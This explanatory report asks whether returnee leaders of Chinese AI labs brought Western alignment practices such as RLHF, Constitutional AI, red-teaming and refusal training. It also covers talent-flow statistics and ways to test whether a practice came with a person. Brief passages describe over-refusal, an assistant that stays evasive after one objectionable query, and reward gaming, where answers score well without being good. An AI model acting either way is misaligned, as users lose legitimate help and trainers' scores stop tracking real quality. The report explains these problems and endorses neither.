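# Returnee founders and research leaders at Chinese AI labs, and whether their alignment practices came from the West

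## What are returnees, and what are preference training, red-teaming and refusal training?

Returnees are researchers from China who studied or worked abroad and now work for a Chinese employer. Several run Chinese AI labs, including Yang Zhilin, who heads Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. Yang earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019 and worked briefly at Meta and Google, according to The National's *Who is Zhilin Yang?* (2026). Most of a chatbot's behavior comes from a late phase of training, in which developers reward some answers over others (preference training), attack the model to find its weak points (red-teaming) and teach it which requests to decline (refusal training). Chinese labs' methods broadly resemble those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Returnees like Yang may have brought these methods with them, but the resemblance may also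 come from published papers, copied model outputs, Chinese law or ordinary commercial sense, and more than one of these explanations can hold for the same lab.

Press accounts of Yang's years in the US are of limited help in tracing the origins of Moonshot's training practices. NDTV's *Who Is Yang Zhilin?*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, credits him with bringing some US workplace culture to the company of roughly 300 people: no titles, little hierarchy, and conference rooms named after rock bands. This influence on the office doesn't show whether US practices also shaped how Moonshot trains its model.

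A Chinese researcher who leaves an American employer for a Chinese lab counts as a returnee even if they stay in the United States. This is possible at ByteDance, whose research team, Seed, has labs and posts in China, Singapore and the United States, according to UDN's *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控*.

### The labs

- Moonshot AI is a start-up that Yang and a university classmate founded in early 2023. An AI-generated digest from Caixin Global puts its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).
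- ByteDance Seed, which dates from 2023, is the AI research team of TikTok's owner and develops the models behind the Doubao assistant. Wu Yonghui, who came from Google, leads it.
- DeepSeek is a start-up whose published designs other labs reuse. Moonshot gave its 2025 model an architecture similar to that of DeepSeek-V3, as the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) acknowledges.
- Qwen is the model family of the e-commerce group Alibaba, and the name of the team that builds it.
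- Hunyuan is the equivalent at Tencent, the owner of WeChat.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to The Business Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO*. One of its founders, Tang Jie, ran the Tsinghua University lab where Yang worked as an undergraduate.

### Post-training, stage by stage

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The model can then continue a paragraph well but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training is all the training after this stage, and it turns the model into an assistant.

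InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its model GPT-3, is the historical template for this kind of training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers, using a set of about 13,000 prompts. In this supervised stage, the model learns from requests paired with good answers.

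Writing good answers is slow, and comparing answers is quicker. So the contractors next ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. From such rankings, over some 33,000 prompts, OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number as its score. The scores have a precise meaning. The difference between two of them is the logarithm of the odds that a person will prefer one answer to the other, which gives

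$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the probability that a person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, since only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. During training, the reward model incurs a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the human's actual choice. If the contractor chose A, the loss is about 0.31. If the contractor chose B, it is about 1.31, and the training step shifts the two scores further.

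Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which is close to the 73% figure only by coincidence. Their reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside the training group 69.6% of the time. People disagree about which answer is better, and that disagreement adds noise to a reward model trained on their choices.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used another 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels at all. There is a known trap in this stage. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so enough optimisation will turn up answers that score well without being good. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model:

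$$\text{score} - \beta \ln \frac{\text{probability of the answer now}}{\text{probability under the supervised model}}$$

If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was before, the penalty is about 2.3 times $\beta$, a constant the developers set.

This sequence of human comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference training is the broader term for any training towards answers that people or other models judge better. In this first large test, contractors preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The training also lowered scores on some public tests of reading and translation, but mixing ordinary text prediction back in greatly reduced these drops.

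When training InstructGPT, OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first, even where a request was potentially harmful, and left the difficult choices this raised to future work. InstructGPT is therefore an example of preference training much more than of refusal training. Ouyang and colleagues write that the model reflects the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". A Chinese lab that uses the same method with its own labellers and instructions does not adopt those preferences.

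Researchers began using RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and had applied it to text by 2019, the year Yang finished at Carnegie Mellon. The InstructGPT paper appeared in March 2022, so he could not have studied it there.

Developers have since added other sources of reward. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or a piece of code, so no one has to judge which answer is preferable. For open-ended requests, many labs use a rubric, a written list of criteria that a human or a model uses to rate an answer. Moonshot used both methods for Kimi K2 and had the model compare pairs of its own answers against rubrics.

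### Constitutional AI

Nine months after InstructGPT, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaced part of the human feedback with feedback from a model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used about ten plain-language principles, called the "constitution", and no human labels for harmfulness.

Their method has a supervised phase and a reinforcement phase. In one of their examples, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and a model that hasn't been trained to be harmless recommends an app for it. The researchers then instruct the model to point out what is harmful in that answer, and then to rewrite it. The rewritten answer advises against the hacking and mentions the legal risk. They repeat this cycle several times, drawing a principle at random for each round, and train the model on the final versions.

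In the reinforcement phase, the model gives two answers to a harmful prompt. A model then answers a multiple-choice question about which one better follows a given principle. These choices replace the contractors' rankings. Bai and colleagues combined them with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and proceeded as in RLHF. People still wrote the principles and judged helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained with ordinary human feedback.

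In a footnote to the paper, the team acknowledges that it chose its principles in a fairly ad hoc way and suggests that developers adapt them to the place where a model will operate. A Chinese lab could follow that suggestion by using Anthropic's procedure with a quite different list of principles.

### Red-teaming and refusal

Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. Anthropic had crowdworkers hold text conversations with its model and bait it into harmful statements. Their prompts tested the model and later supplied training data for Constitutional AI. Labs can automate red-teaming by having one model write the attacks, the target model answer them, and another model judge whether they succeeded. *Kimi K2* describes such a set-up. A low attack success rate may mean that the model is robust or that the attacks were weak, and the percentage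 alone does not show which.

A model refuses when it declines to answer a request. Developers train models to refuse with the methods already described, either by showing them examples of refusals or by scoring a refusal above a harmful answer. They can also add a separate filter that blocks the request or the reply. A user may be unable to tell a trained refusal from a block by the filter.

Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, and refusal training easily causes it. Bai and colleagues found it in their earlier assistant, which often refused controversial questions and, after one objectionable query, could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. This happened because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues observe that an assistant that says "I don't know" to everything would be harmless but useless. To fix the problem, they trained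 for refusals that engage with the request and explain the objection. How a model declines is therefore partly a design decision that can be compared between labs.

### Open weights and distillation

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Newspapers often call such models open-source, though the training data usually stay private. Moonshot released two versions of Kimi K2, from before and after post-training, so outsiders can ask both the same question and see what post-training changed. Anyone with the hardware can also train the model further and remove refusals the developer put in.

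Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models. For Kimi K2's supervised stage, Moonshot had an earlier model, K1.5, and several in-house specialist models write candidate answers. Training on a competitor's outputs is disputed. If a lab trains on answers from ChatGPT or Claude, its own model may pick up the way they decline requests, even if no one at the lab chose it or ever worked in California. ByteDance's co-founder Zhang Yiming reportedly opposes distillation as a shortcut, according to an August 2026 headline summary in DoNews' *字节Seed*, but this doesn't establish what the training data contain.

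### Anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. English-speaking specialists use "safety" roughly for avoiding harm from a system that malfunctions or misbehaves, and "security" for protection against an adversary. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for clearer Chinese technical vocabulary, gives the example of the British government's AI Safety Institute, which was later renamed the AI Security Institute. People interpreted the new name as a shift in policy, but a literal Chinese translation would be the same for both names. The paper recommends a distinct term, 安保性, for security.

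This ambiguity makes translated policies and job titles hard to compare across labs. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns that it often blurs Chinese discussions of extreme AI risk. In December 2024 DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, a ByteDance subsidiary and others signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, translated as "safety" in the English version. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes that the pledge shows Chinese firms had adopted the concerns of Western safety researchers, though Western readers could take it that way. Official English texts also switch between "safety" and "security". The *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has "safety" in its title but commits to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", a formula from Chinese foreign policy.

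A recent example is the department that ByteDance's Seed set up in October 2026 with the English name Model-Alignment & Preparedness. English reports, such as Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*, use the phrase "AI safety and alignment". In Chinese, Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* uses *anquan* both for the new department's subject and for the company-wide compliance systems in which Chinese developers have mostly kept such work. Those systems could cover data protection or content rules as well as model behaviour, so the department's duties are a better guide to its work than the word *anquan*. Lianhe Zaobao reports that it will write rules for model behaviour, build evaluations, carry out alignment training and guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. An English-speaking researcher would call most of that work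 safety.

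## Which leaders of Chinese labs trained or worked in the United States, and on what?

While they were in the United States, most of the best-known returnees worked on language-model architectures, machine translation, computer vision and software agents, not on safety in that English sense. Of the eight people in the table, only Zhou Hao and Xu Jiang have a clear record in the reinforcement-learning stage of post-training, and Xu Jiang now makes robots. The last column gives each person's most recent job according to press reports and profile sites, and in one or two cases that information is more than a year old.

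| Person | Study and work abroad | Main work there | Preference training or safety? | Latest reported post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang Zhilin | Carnegie Mellon doctorate, 2015–2019; internships at Facebook (2017) and Google (from 2018) | Transformer-XL, XLNet | No | Chief executive, Moonshot AI |
| Wu Yonghui | UC Riverside doctorate, 2008; Google, 2008–2025 | Search ranking, translation, Gemini | Unclear; senior role on Gemini | Head of foundational research, ByteDance Seed |
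| Yao Shunyu | Princeton doctorate; OpenAI, 2024–2025 | Agents | Post-training in the broad sense | Chief AI scientist, Tencent |
| Tian Yonglong | MIT doctorate; Google, then OpenAI, before July 2026 | Computer vision, generative models | No | Head of multimodal models, Tencent Hunyuan |
| Zhou Hao | Google DeepMind, to about January 2026 | Reinforcement learning for Gemini | Yes, post-training | Head of post-training research, Alibaba Qwen |
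| Jiang Daxin | Doctorate at Buffalo, New York; Microsoft, from 2007, in Beijing | Search and language processing | No | Chief executive, StepFun |
| Zhou Jingren | Microsoft | Large-scale data systems | No | Chief technology officer, Alibaba Cloud |
| Xu Jiang | OpenAI, to June 2023 | InstructGPT, GPT-4 | Yes, RLHF | Founder, Light Robotics |

### Moonshot's founders

According to *Archives*, the dated list of papers and internships on his website, Yang spent May to August 2017 at Facebook AI Research (Facebook is now Meta), with Jason Weston as his mentor. In May 2018 he started an internship at Google Brain under Quoc Le. He did both during his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where Ruslan Salakhutdinov and William Cohen were his advisers.

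The Business Times' *归国者* ("Returnees") places Yang's work at Google and Meta after his doctorate, but he did it as a student intern. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a follow-up study for the Carnegie Endowment, write that Yang returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot, but he returned about four years earlier. In posts that Combs collected in *Moonshot AI's Zhilin Yang had job offer from Apple, former professor says*, Salakhutdinov recalls that Yang had an offer from Apple but was "quite determined to go back and build a start-up" as he finished in 2019. That start-up was Recurrent AI. By 2021 it was working with Huawei's cloud business on a Chinese language model called Pangu, and Yang also took part in Wu Dao, a large-model project of the Beijing Academy of AI, according to Caixin Global. Yang's own list of papers for 2022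 includes one on GLM, the language-model design that gave Z.ai's GLM models their name.

The four years matter because Yang was in China when InstructGPT and ChatGPT appeared, while someone who returned in 2023 might have been working at an American company.

Almost all of Yang's American papers deal with the stage before post-training. The first of the two famous ones, Dai, Yang and colleagues' *Transformer-XL* (2019), addresses a limit of the transformer, the standard design for language models. Transformers were usually trained on text cut into pieces of fixed length. A model starting a new piece had no access to the previous one, so a "she" might refer to a name in text the model could no longer use. Transformer-XL stores the internal results it computed for the previous piece and uses them when processing the next. This requires tracking how far apart two words are instead of where each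 one sits in its own piece, so the paper introduces a new way of encoding position. The second paper, *XLNet* (June 2019), trains a model to predict the words of a passage in many different orders, so that it learns to use the words on both sides of a gap.

This work is visibly connected to how much text Moonshot's model can handle, but not to how the model behaves. Moonshot's first strategy was "long context", meaning a chatbot that could take in very long documents. According to Caixin Global, its chatbot Kimi handled 200,000 Chinese characters at its launch in October 2023 and 2 million a few months later. I would expect a founder who had spent his doctorate on the limits of how much text a model can handle to start there.

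Yang's closest work to human feedback was a method called Mechanical Turker Descent, published in November 2017, three months after the Facebook internship. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site taught software agents to carry out written commands in a text adventure game. Each worker wrote training examples for their own agent, and the workers competed over whose agent did best on everyone else's examples. The researchers then pooled the examples and trained a shared agent for the next round. The workers supplied demonstrations, much as OpenAI's contractors later did in the first stage of InstructGPT, but they did not rank answers, and there was no reward model. Yang's other projects, a set of questions that require facts from several documents (HotpotQA) and a fix for a mathematical limitation in the last layer of language models, were even less related to human feedback. Siebel Scholars'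 *Zhilin Yang* singles out the language model fix as his notable work up to that point.

Caixin Global reports that two of Yang's co-founders came from Tsinghua. Zhou Xinyu, a bandmate of Yang's there, took charge of model training, and Zhang Yutao, a classmate who had worked with Yang at Recurrent AI, became chief technology officer. Wu Yuxin has the clearest American record of the co-founders. He worked at Facebook AI Research, where he wrote *Group Normalization* (2018) with Kaiming He. That paper is about image recognition and describes a way to keep the numbers inside a network within a workable range when the network trains on only a few images at a time.

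### Wu Yonghui and ByteDance

Wu Yonghui's case is different, because he spent seventeen years at Google and left in 2025, well after RLHF had become routine. He studied at Nanjing University and took his doctorate at the University of California, Riverside, in 2008. Google Research's *Yonghui Wu* has him joining in September 2008 as an engineer on search ranking and moving to the Google Brain team in January 2015. (Yicai Global's *China's TikTok Owner Taps Google AI Expert Wu Yonghui* gives 2014 for the move. Google's own page seems the safer guide.)

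At Google Brain, Wu was first author of *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), the paper behind the company's switch to neural networks for translation. He and his colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise the system's BLEU score, a common automatic measure of how many short runs of words a machine translation shares with a human one. The score rose, but people did not rate the translations higher. This was an early, mild version of a problem in RLHF, where a model learns to score higher without getting better. Wu had therefore met the problem six years before InstructGPT, although the score came from a formula and he did not use a model of human preferences.

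Google made him a vice president of research at Google DeepMind in September 2023. Osawa and Victor, in *Veteran Google Researcher Joins ByteDance as AI Rivalry Intensifies*, describe him as one of the key researchers in charge of the Gemini models. Someone that senior would have known, at least in outline, how Gemini's post-training worked. That doesn't mean he designed any of it, and public accounts of his career focus on search, translation and Gemini as a whole.

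Wu reportedly started at ByteDance on 17 February 2025. TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025) describes his post as close to a chief scientist's, responsible for infrastructure and algorithms and reporting directly to the chief executive, Liang Rubo. Zhu Wenjia headed Seed at the time, and several of Zhu's team leaders began reporting to Wu. Later reports often describe Wu as leading all of Seed.

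Wu Yonghui may never have moved to China. Two unofficial profiles, Tech Buzz China's *WU Yonghui (吴永辉)* (2026) and LabIndex's *Wu Yonghui (吴永辉)*, place him in San Jose, California, near Google's headquarters. Yet The Business Times lists him among researchers going back to China, and Mint names him as a prized recruit in an article about people "coming home". If the profiles are right, he changed employers without moving. He is a returnee in the sense used here either way, but newspapers count people as returnees when they take new jobs, without checking where they live.

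Some of the people ByteDance hired from Google did not stay long. Qiao Siyuan, who has a doctorate from Johns Hopkins and had worked at Google Brain and Google DeepMind, joined Seed in early 2025, after Wu. By November he had gone to Meta, according to TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance's Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025). Jiang Lu, who had led a video-generation project at Google, joined ByteDance in February 2024 to run the same kind of research and left for Apple in 2025. Universities lose returnees too. Wu Yi, a former OpenAI researcher who returned in 2020 to teach at Tsinghua, left for Meta in April 2026, which The Business Times attributes partly to Meta's offer and partly to his difficulty settling in. Researchers who leave may still have passed on their methods, but someone who stays less than a year has little time to do so.

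### Yao Shunyu and Tian Yonglong at Tencent

Yao Shunyu, whom some English-language reports call Vinces Yao, was born in 1998. He went from Tsinghua to a doctorate at Princeton, did research at Microsoft during the doctorate, and joined OpenAI in June 2024, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent bets its AI future on 28-year-old from OpenAI* (2026). Tencent announced him as its chief AI scientist in December 2025, so he spent at most eighteen months at OpenAI. Unlike Wu, he moved back to China, and he told a conference in January 2026 that it felt "great to be back" (Yu, 2026).

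Yao Shunyu works on agents, language models that take actions as well as write text. LabIndex's *Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨)* credits him with ReAct (2022), a method in which a model alternates between writing out its reasoning and taking an action, such as a web search, then reads the result before continuing. He also helped create SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives a model a real bug report from a software project and runs the project's own tests on the proposed fix. At OpenAI he was a core contributor to Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and to Deep Research, which searches for material and writes reports.

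Developers usually teach agents their skills through reinforcement learning after the text-prediction stage, so this is post-training in the broad sense. But the reward tends to depend on whether the agent completed the task, and very little on what it should refuse to do or how it should talk to an angry person. According to LabIndex, Yao has rebuilt Tencent's pretraining and reinforcement learning systems since February 2026, and this work produced a new model, Hy3-Preview, in under three months.

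Tian Yonglong joined Yao in July 2026. He has a doctorate from MIT and worked on computer vision and generative models at Google Research, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. TechNode (2026) reports that he now leads work on multimodal models (those that handle images or video along with text) and answers to Yao. Yicai Global's *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says* describes the same research background, which does not include preference training or refusals.

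### Zhou Hao and Xu Jiang, who did work on post-training

Zhou Hao is the first person to consider as someone who could have carried Western post-training into a Chinese lab, because his job at Alibaba is very close to the one he had at Google. The Business Times describes him as the former head of reinforcement learning for Gemini and dates his move to Alibaba to January 2026. In March, KrASIA's *Alibaba hires DeepMind researcher for Qwen* reported that he would replace Yu Bowen as the lead of Qwen's post-training research, shortly after Qwen's technical lead, Lin Junyang, had left.

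"Reinforcement learning" covers rewards for correct mathematics and working code as well as rewards for answers that people like, and his title at Google does not show which of these he worked on. Qwen had also been releasing chat models for more than two years when he arrived, so whatever those earlier models have in common with Gemini or ChatGPT did not come from him.

Xu Jiang has the strongest alignment credentials in the table. He is a primary author of the InstructGPT paper, which describes the work as a joint project of OpenAI's alignment team. Under the name Roger Jiang, which he also uses, OpenAI's list of GPT-4 contributors credits him with foundational work on RLHF and with investigations of the training data. If these methods spread mainly through people, the obvious next step for him would have been a Chinese language-model lab.

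Shen reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer launches robotics start-up, joining race to produce intelligent machines* that Jiang left OpenAI in June 2023 and founded Light Robotics in Singapore in August 2024 to make companion robots for consumers. The company has an office in Shenzhen and set up a subsidiary in Shanghai. It's debatable whether founding a company in Singapore makes him a returnee. One case proves little, but it shows that an RLHF expert can move without bringing RLHF to the labs that make chatbots.

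### Microsoft careers, and where Microsoft's lab is

Jiang Daxin of StepFun, a Shanghai start-up, spent sixteen years at Microsoft, and Zhou Jingren of Alibaba also came from Microsoft. A Microsoft career does not necessarily involve working in the United States, because Microsoft Research Asia is in Beijing. A researcher could spend a whole career there, publishing in English with colleagues in Redmond, without ever living in the United States.

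Jiang is close to that description. According to Tech Buzz China's *JIANG Daxin (姜大昕)* (2026), he earned a doctorate at the State University of New York at Buffalo and taught at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. He joined Microsoft's Beijing lab in 2007, rose to corporate vice president, and has run StepFun since 2023. His time in the United States therefore ended before 2007, a decade before researchers first tried RLHF on Atari games. Microsoft gave him access to an American company's research for much longer, but he worked there in China, alongside Chinese colleagues who had never left.

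Zhou Jingren worked at Microsoft, though the dates are harder to establish than what he worked on. He co-authored the 2008 paper on SCOPE, Microsoft's system for querying enormous collections of web data on thousands of machines. Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3* lists him as chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business and head of Tongyi Lab, the home of Qwen. His interests seem to have changed little. In *Efficient and Reliable Systems for Building Foundation Models at Scale*, he discusses how to train and run very large models reliably, and treats post-training as a workload the system must handle. That kind of engineering determines how fast a lab can do reinforcement learning, but not which answers are rewarded.

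### How many researchers go back

The people above were selected because they are prominent, so they don't show how common such moves are. Sheehan and Zhuang used a sample drawn before anyone knew who would leave. It consisted of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, one of the most important AI conferences, and Sheehan had helped compile it for a 2020 study of talent flows. Of these researchers, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working or studying at US institutions at the time. In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of the 100 were still at US institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were elsewhere.

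The ten include Yang. Two of them founded start-ups, two took leadership roles at big technology companies, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. Because this small group includes so many senior people, the low percentage doesn't settle the question of influence. The percentage is also imprecise because it is based on only 100 people. If we treat them as a random sample, the true share going to China could be from about 6% to 17%.

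The Economist published a seemingly very different figure in March 2026. It traced the education of almost 4,000 authors from a random sample of 600 NeurIPS 2025 papers. Among Chinese researchers with graduate degrees from abroad, 28% had returned to China, up from 12% in 2019. These percentages measure how many had returned by each date, not how many return each year.

The Economist also points to two weaknesses in the sample. Chinese academics have stronger incentives to publish at NeurIPS, because a paper there can earn them a promotion, and leading American talent increasingly works in frontier labs that keep their research secret. I think both push the figure up. A Chinese-born researcher who joins OpenAI in California may stop publishing and drop out of the count, while one who becomes a professor in Beijing has an incentive to keep submitting.

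Newspapers have since repeated both results many times, which can make them look like the findings of many separate studies. The Business Times took its 12% and 28% figures from The Economist, which took its 87% figure from Carnegie.

The Financial Times has reported headhunters' tally of thirty-odd moves. Mint follows one of these headhunters, the Beijing recruiter Allen Sun, who booked a trip to Menlo Park when Meta announced in April 2026 that it would lay off a tenth of its staff. Some of his clients let him match or exceed Silicon Valley pay. The tally is good evidence that senior people are moving now, which is too recent for either NeurIPS sample to show. But recruiters have no reason to count the people who declined, and we don't know how many others might have gone, so we can't tell whether thirty is a large share.

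### DeepSeek's staff

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a free database of research publications, to look up the career histories of the 223 researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. They found affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 (55%) had only been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Forty-nine, about a quarter, had been at an American institution at some point, 31 of them for a single year.

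The Hoover Institution published an update by the same two researchers in June 2026. By then DeepSeek had seven papers with 356 authors in total, but the proportions had barely changed. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had been only at Chinese institutions and 80 (30%) had some American affiliation. The 31 people who signed all seven papers look somewhat more international, since just ten had been only at Chinese institutions.

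Some of the profiles behind these figures have probably merged two or more people, because OpenAlex assembles them largely by software and many Chinese researchers share a name once it is written in Latin letters. The list of American institutions in the 2025 study includes Boston Children's Hospital, a fuel-cell manufacturer, Creative Commons and ORCID, the registry that issues identification numbers to researchers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, appears as someone who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although he is known for having made his career in China. A merged profile has extra countries, papers and citations, so the finding that authors with American ties are the most accomplished at DeepSeek may partly result from merged profiles.

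Zegart and Johnston place Guo Daya, a core contributor to DeepSeek's R1 model, at Microsoft Research in the United Kingdom. This may be an error, because Guo did research at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing as a doctoral student, and a database could easily list that under the wrong country. The Economist looked at degrees instead of affiliations and found that none of R1's core contributors had a degree from outside China. Some could still have had foreign affiliations, since a visiting year or an internship doesn't lead to a degree.

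DeepSeek's papers also credit people who are not researchers. Of the 197 people on the V3 report, 30 worked on data annotation and 17 on business and compliance. The annotators are relevant to a study of post-training because they are the sort of staff who write and compare sample answers. They rarely feature in stories about star returnees.

DeepSeek's leadership and most of its staff trained in China, which makes it a useful comparison with Moonshot and ByteDance. Even with a generous allowance for errors, though, some of its people have American experience. Pan Zizheng chose DeepSeek over Nvidia in 2023, according to The Business Times.

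### Why the figures fit together

The figures 10%, 28%, a quarter and thirty people measure different things, and an example with invented round numbers shows how all four can be true at once.

Suppose 1,000 researchers from China take graduate degrees abroad. Two hundred go home as soon as they finish, and 800 find work in the United States. Over the next six years, 80 of the 800 move back to China. Someone who follows the 800, as Sheehan and Zhuang followed their 100, will report that 10% went back. Someone who looks at all 1,000, as The Economist's journalists did, will find 280 in China, or 28%. If a Chinese lab hires 50 of those 280, along with 150 people who never left, a study of its staff will show that a quarter have been abroad. A recruiter who placed 30 of the 80 will correctly report 30 moves.

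It is plausible that 200 go straight home. In the latest American census of new doctorates, which Mint cites, four in five of some 6,700 Chinese nationals said they intended to stay in the United States. The other fifth did not, though the census covers every field and records only intentions. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample misses anyone who had gone home before the 2019 count, and it would have missed Yang if the count had come a year later.

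## How could one tell whether a practice came with a person?

A headcount shows how many people could have carried a practice from an American lab to a Chinese one, but not whether anyone did. Finding out requires asking four questions about a specific person and practice. Was the practice in use at the person's former employer while they worked there (timing)? Is it specific to that employer, or could anyone have read about it (specificity)? Does the person run the team that would have to adopt it (control)? Did the lab change after hiring the person in a way that labs without such a leader did not (comparison)? A bad enough result on timing nearly rules a person out, while a good result on any of the four only makes their influence more likely.

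### Timing

A practice could have come with a person only if the old employer began using it before the person left and the new lab adopted it after the person joined.

Yang cannot have learned on the job in the United States how to train a chat assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). His American research ended in 2019, and OpenAI did not publish InstructGPT until 2022. Labs often use a method for months before they write it up, so a gap of a few months would prove little, but this gap is more than two years.

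Yang could still have read about the practice, as anyone could. His doctorate probably made the papers easier to use, which would be an effect of his American training even though he brought no practice back with him. The result also covers only Yang, and a researcher who joined Moonshot from an American lab in 2024 might pass the same test.

Wu worked at Google from 2008 until early 2025, so he was there throughout Gemini's development. He could have learned how Google ranked answers, tested for harmful behaviour and trained refusals, but so could every other engineer who worked on Gemini. He was also in the US when OpenAI and Anthropic developed their own methods, but he didn't work at either company.

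The second date is more informative in his case. He joined ByteDance in February 2025, so anything Seed was already doing in 2024 did not come with him, even if it closely resembles Google's practice.

### Specificity

The weight of a resemblance depends on how many labs would show it anyway. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that a new research head brought a practice with him, and that the lab would certainly use it if he had. Suppose also that a share $q$ of labs use it without any such person. Once someone finds the practice at his lab, the probability that he brought it becomes

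$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

If $p$ is 20%, an invented figure, finding a practice that 95% of labs use anyway raises it to about 21%, while finding one that only 5% use anyway raises it to about 83%.

RLHF is so common that its presence at a Chinese lab is almost no evidence about who brought it. Specific details that two labs share, such as an unusual list of harm categories or the same mistake, are better evidence.

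Economists have run a version of this test on chip engineers. In *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) searched patent records for people who had patented at American semiconductor firms and later did so in Korea or Taiwan. They found 78 probable matches by name and kept 28 after discarding the doubtful ones. Applicants for an American patent must disclose the earlier inventions they know to be relevant, so citations can help trace where an engineer's knowledge came from. The 28 engineers' later patents contained 572 citations, of which 8.39% were to the engineer's former employer.

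That figure means little without a baseline, because a big chip company owns many patents. For each cited patent, the researchers picked an uncited one from the same technology class and about the same date. Only 3.49% of these belonged to the old employer. The old employer received about 48 citations against 20 expected, a gap too large to be chance. Citations to its state or region were only slightly above the baseline (19.76% against 17.13%), which could easily be chance. If AI researchers are similar, one should look for traces of Google's practices at ByteDance, rather than of American practice in general.

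The citing patents were the engineers' own, so the study shows that they kept building on what they knew, but not that their new colleagues learned it.

This test is hard to apply to AI labs. The most telling resemblance would be a practice that Google never published, but outsiders couldn't recognise it at ByteDance because they have never seen it at Google. The order of events can sometimes help. If a Chinese lab describes an unusual method before the American lab where one of its leaders used to work does, the method can't have come from a published paper. Even then, the two labs may have had the same idea independently. Copying an American model's outputs can also transfer some of its peculiarities to a Chinese one.

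### Control

A person who runs a team can impose a practice without persuading others. Yang clearly has that authority as Moonshot's chief executive. But a chief executive is responsible for everything a company does, including methods that a junior engineer found in a paper, so his authority doesn't show that the idea was his. His co-founder Zhou Xinyu reportedly ran model training day to day.

Wu's control seems to have grown from part of Seed's work to the whole team, so a change to Seed's reward models in 2026 is easier to connect with him than one made in his first month. Even with control of the whole team, he may not decide everything that Doubao users experience, since a company-wide compliance filter could block a reply that Seed's model produced.

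*Return migration and geography of innovation in MNEs* (Choudhury, 2016) supports the idea that managers matter. It uses data on 1,315 employees at the Indian research centre of a Fortune 500 technology company. Fixed personnel rules assigned new graduates to managers, so returnees couldn't choose the best ones, which would have made it hard to separate the manager's effect from the graduates' ability. Graduates who reported to returnees filed disproportionately more US patents. Choudhury also found some evidence that the returnees passed on knowledge from the company's headquarters.

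The headquarters and the Indian centre belonged to the same company, which had good reason to want that knowledge to pass between them, whereas Google has no such reason to share its knowledge with ByteDance. Patent counts also measure how much the graduates invented, not whether they worked in an American way.

Choudhury, Khanna and Makridis (2020), in *Do Managers Matter?*, studied the heads of 42 public research labs in India, who took up their posts at different times between 1994 and 2006. New heads who shared their superiors' support for the national research reforms raised patenting by 58% and licensing revenue from multinationals by 75%. Similarly, Wu, who reports to ByteDance's chief executive, can probably change a lot where the two agree, and much less where he would like more caution than the company does.

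### Comparison

Suppose a lab used three of ten listed safety practices before it hired a returnee and eight a year later, while labs without a returnee went from three to seven over the same year. The lab gained five practices and the others gained four, so only one can be attributed to the returnee. Economists call this calculation, the change in one group minus the change in the other, difference-in-differences.

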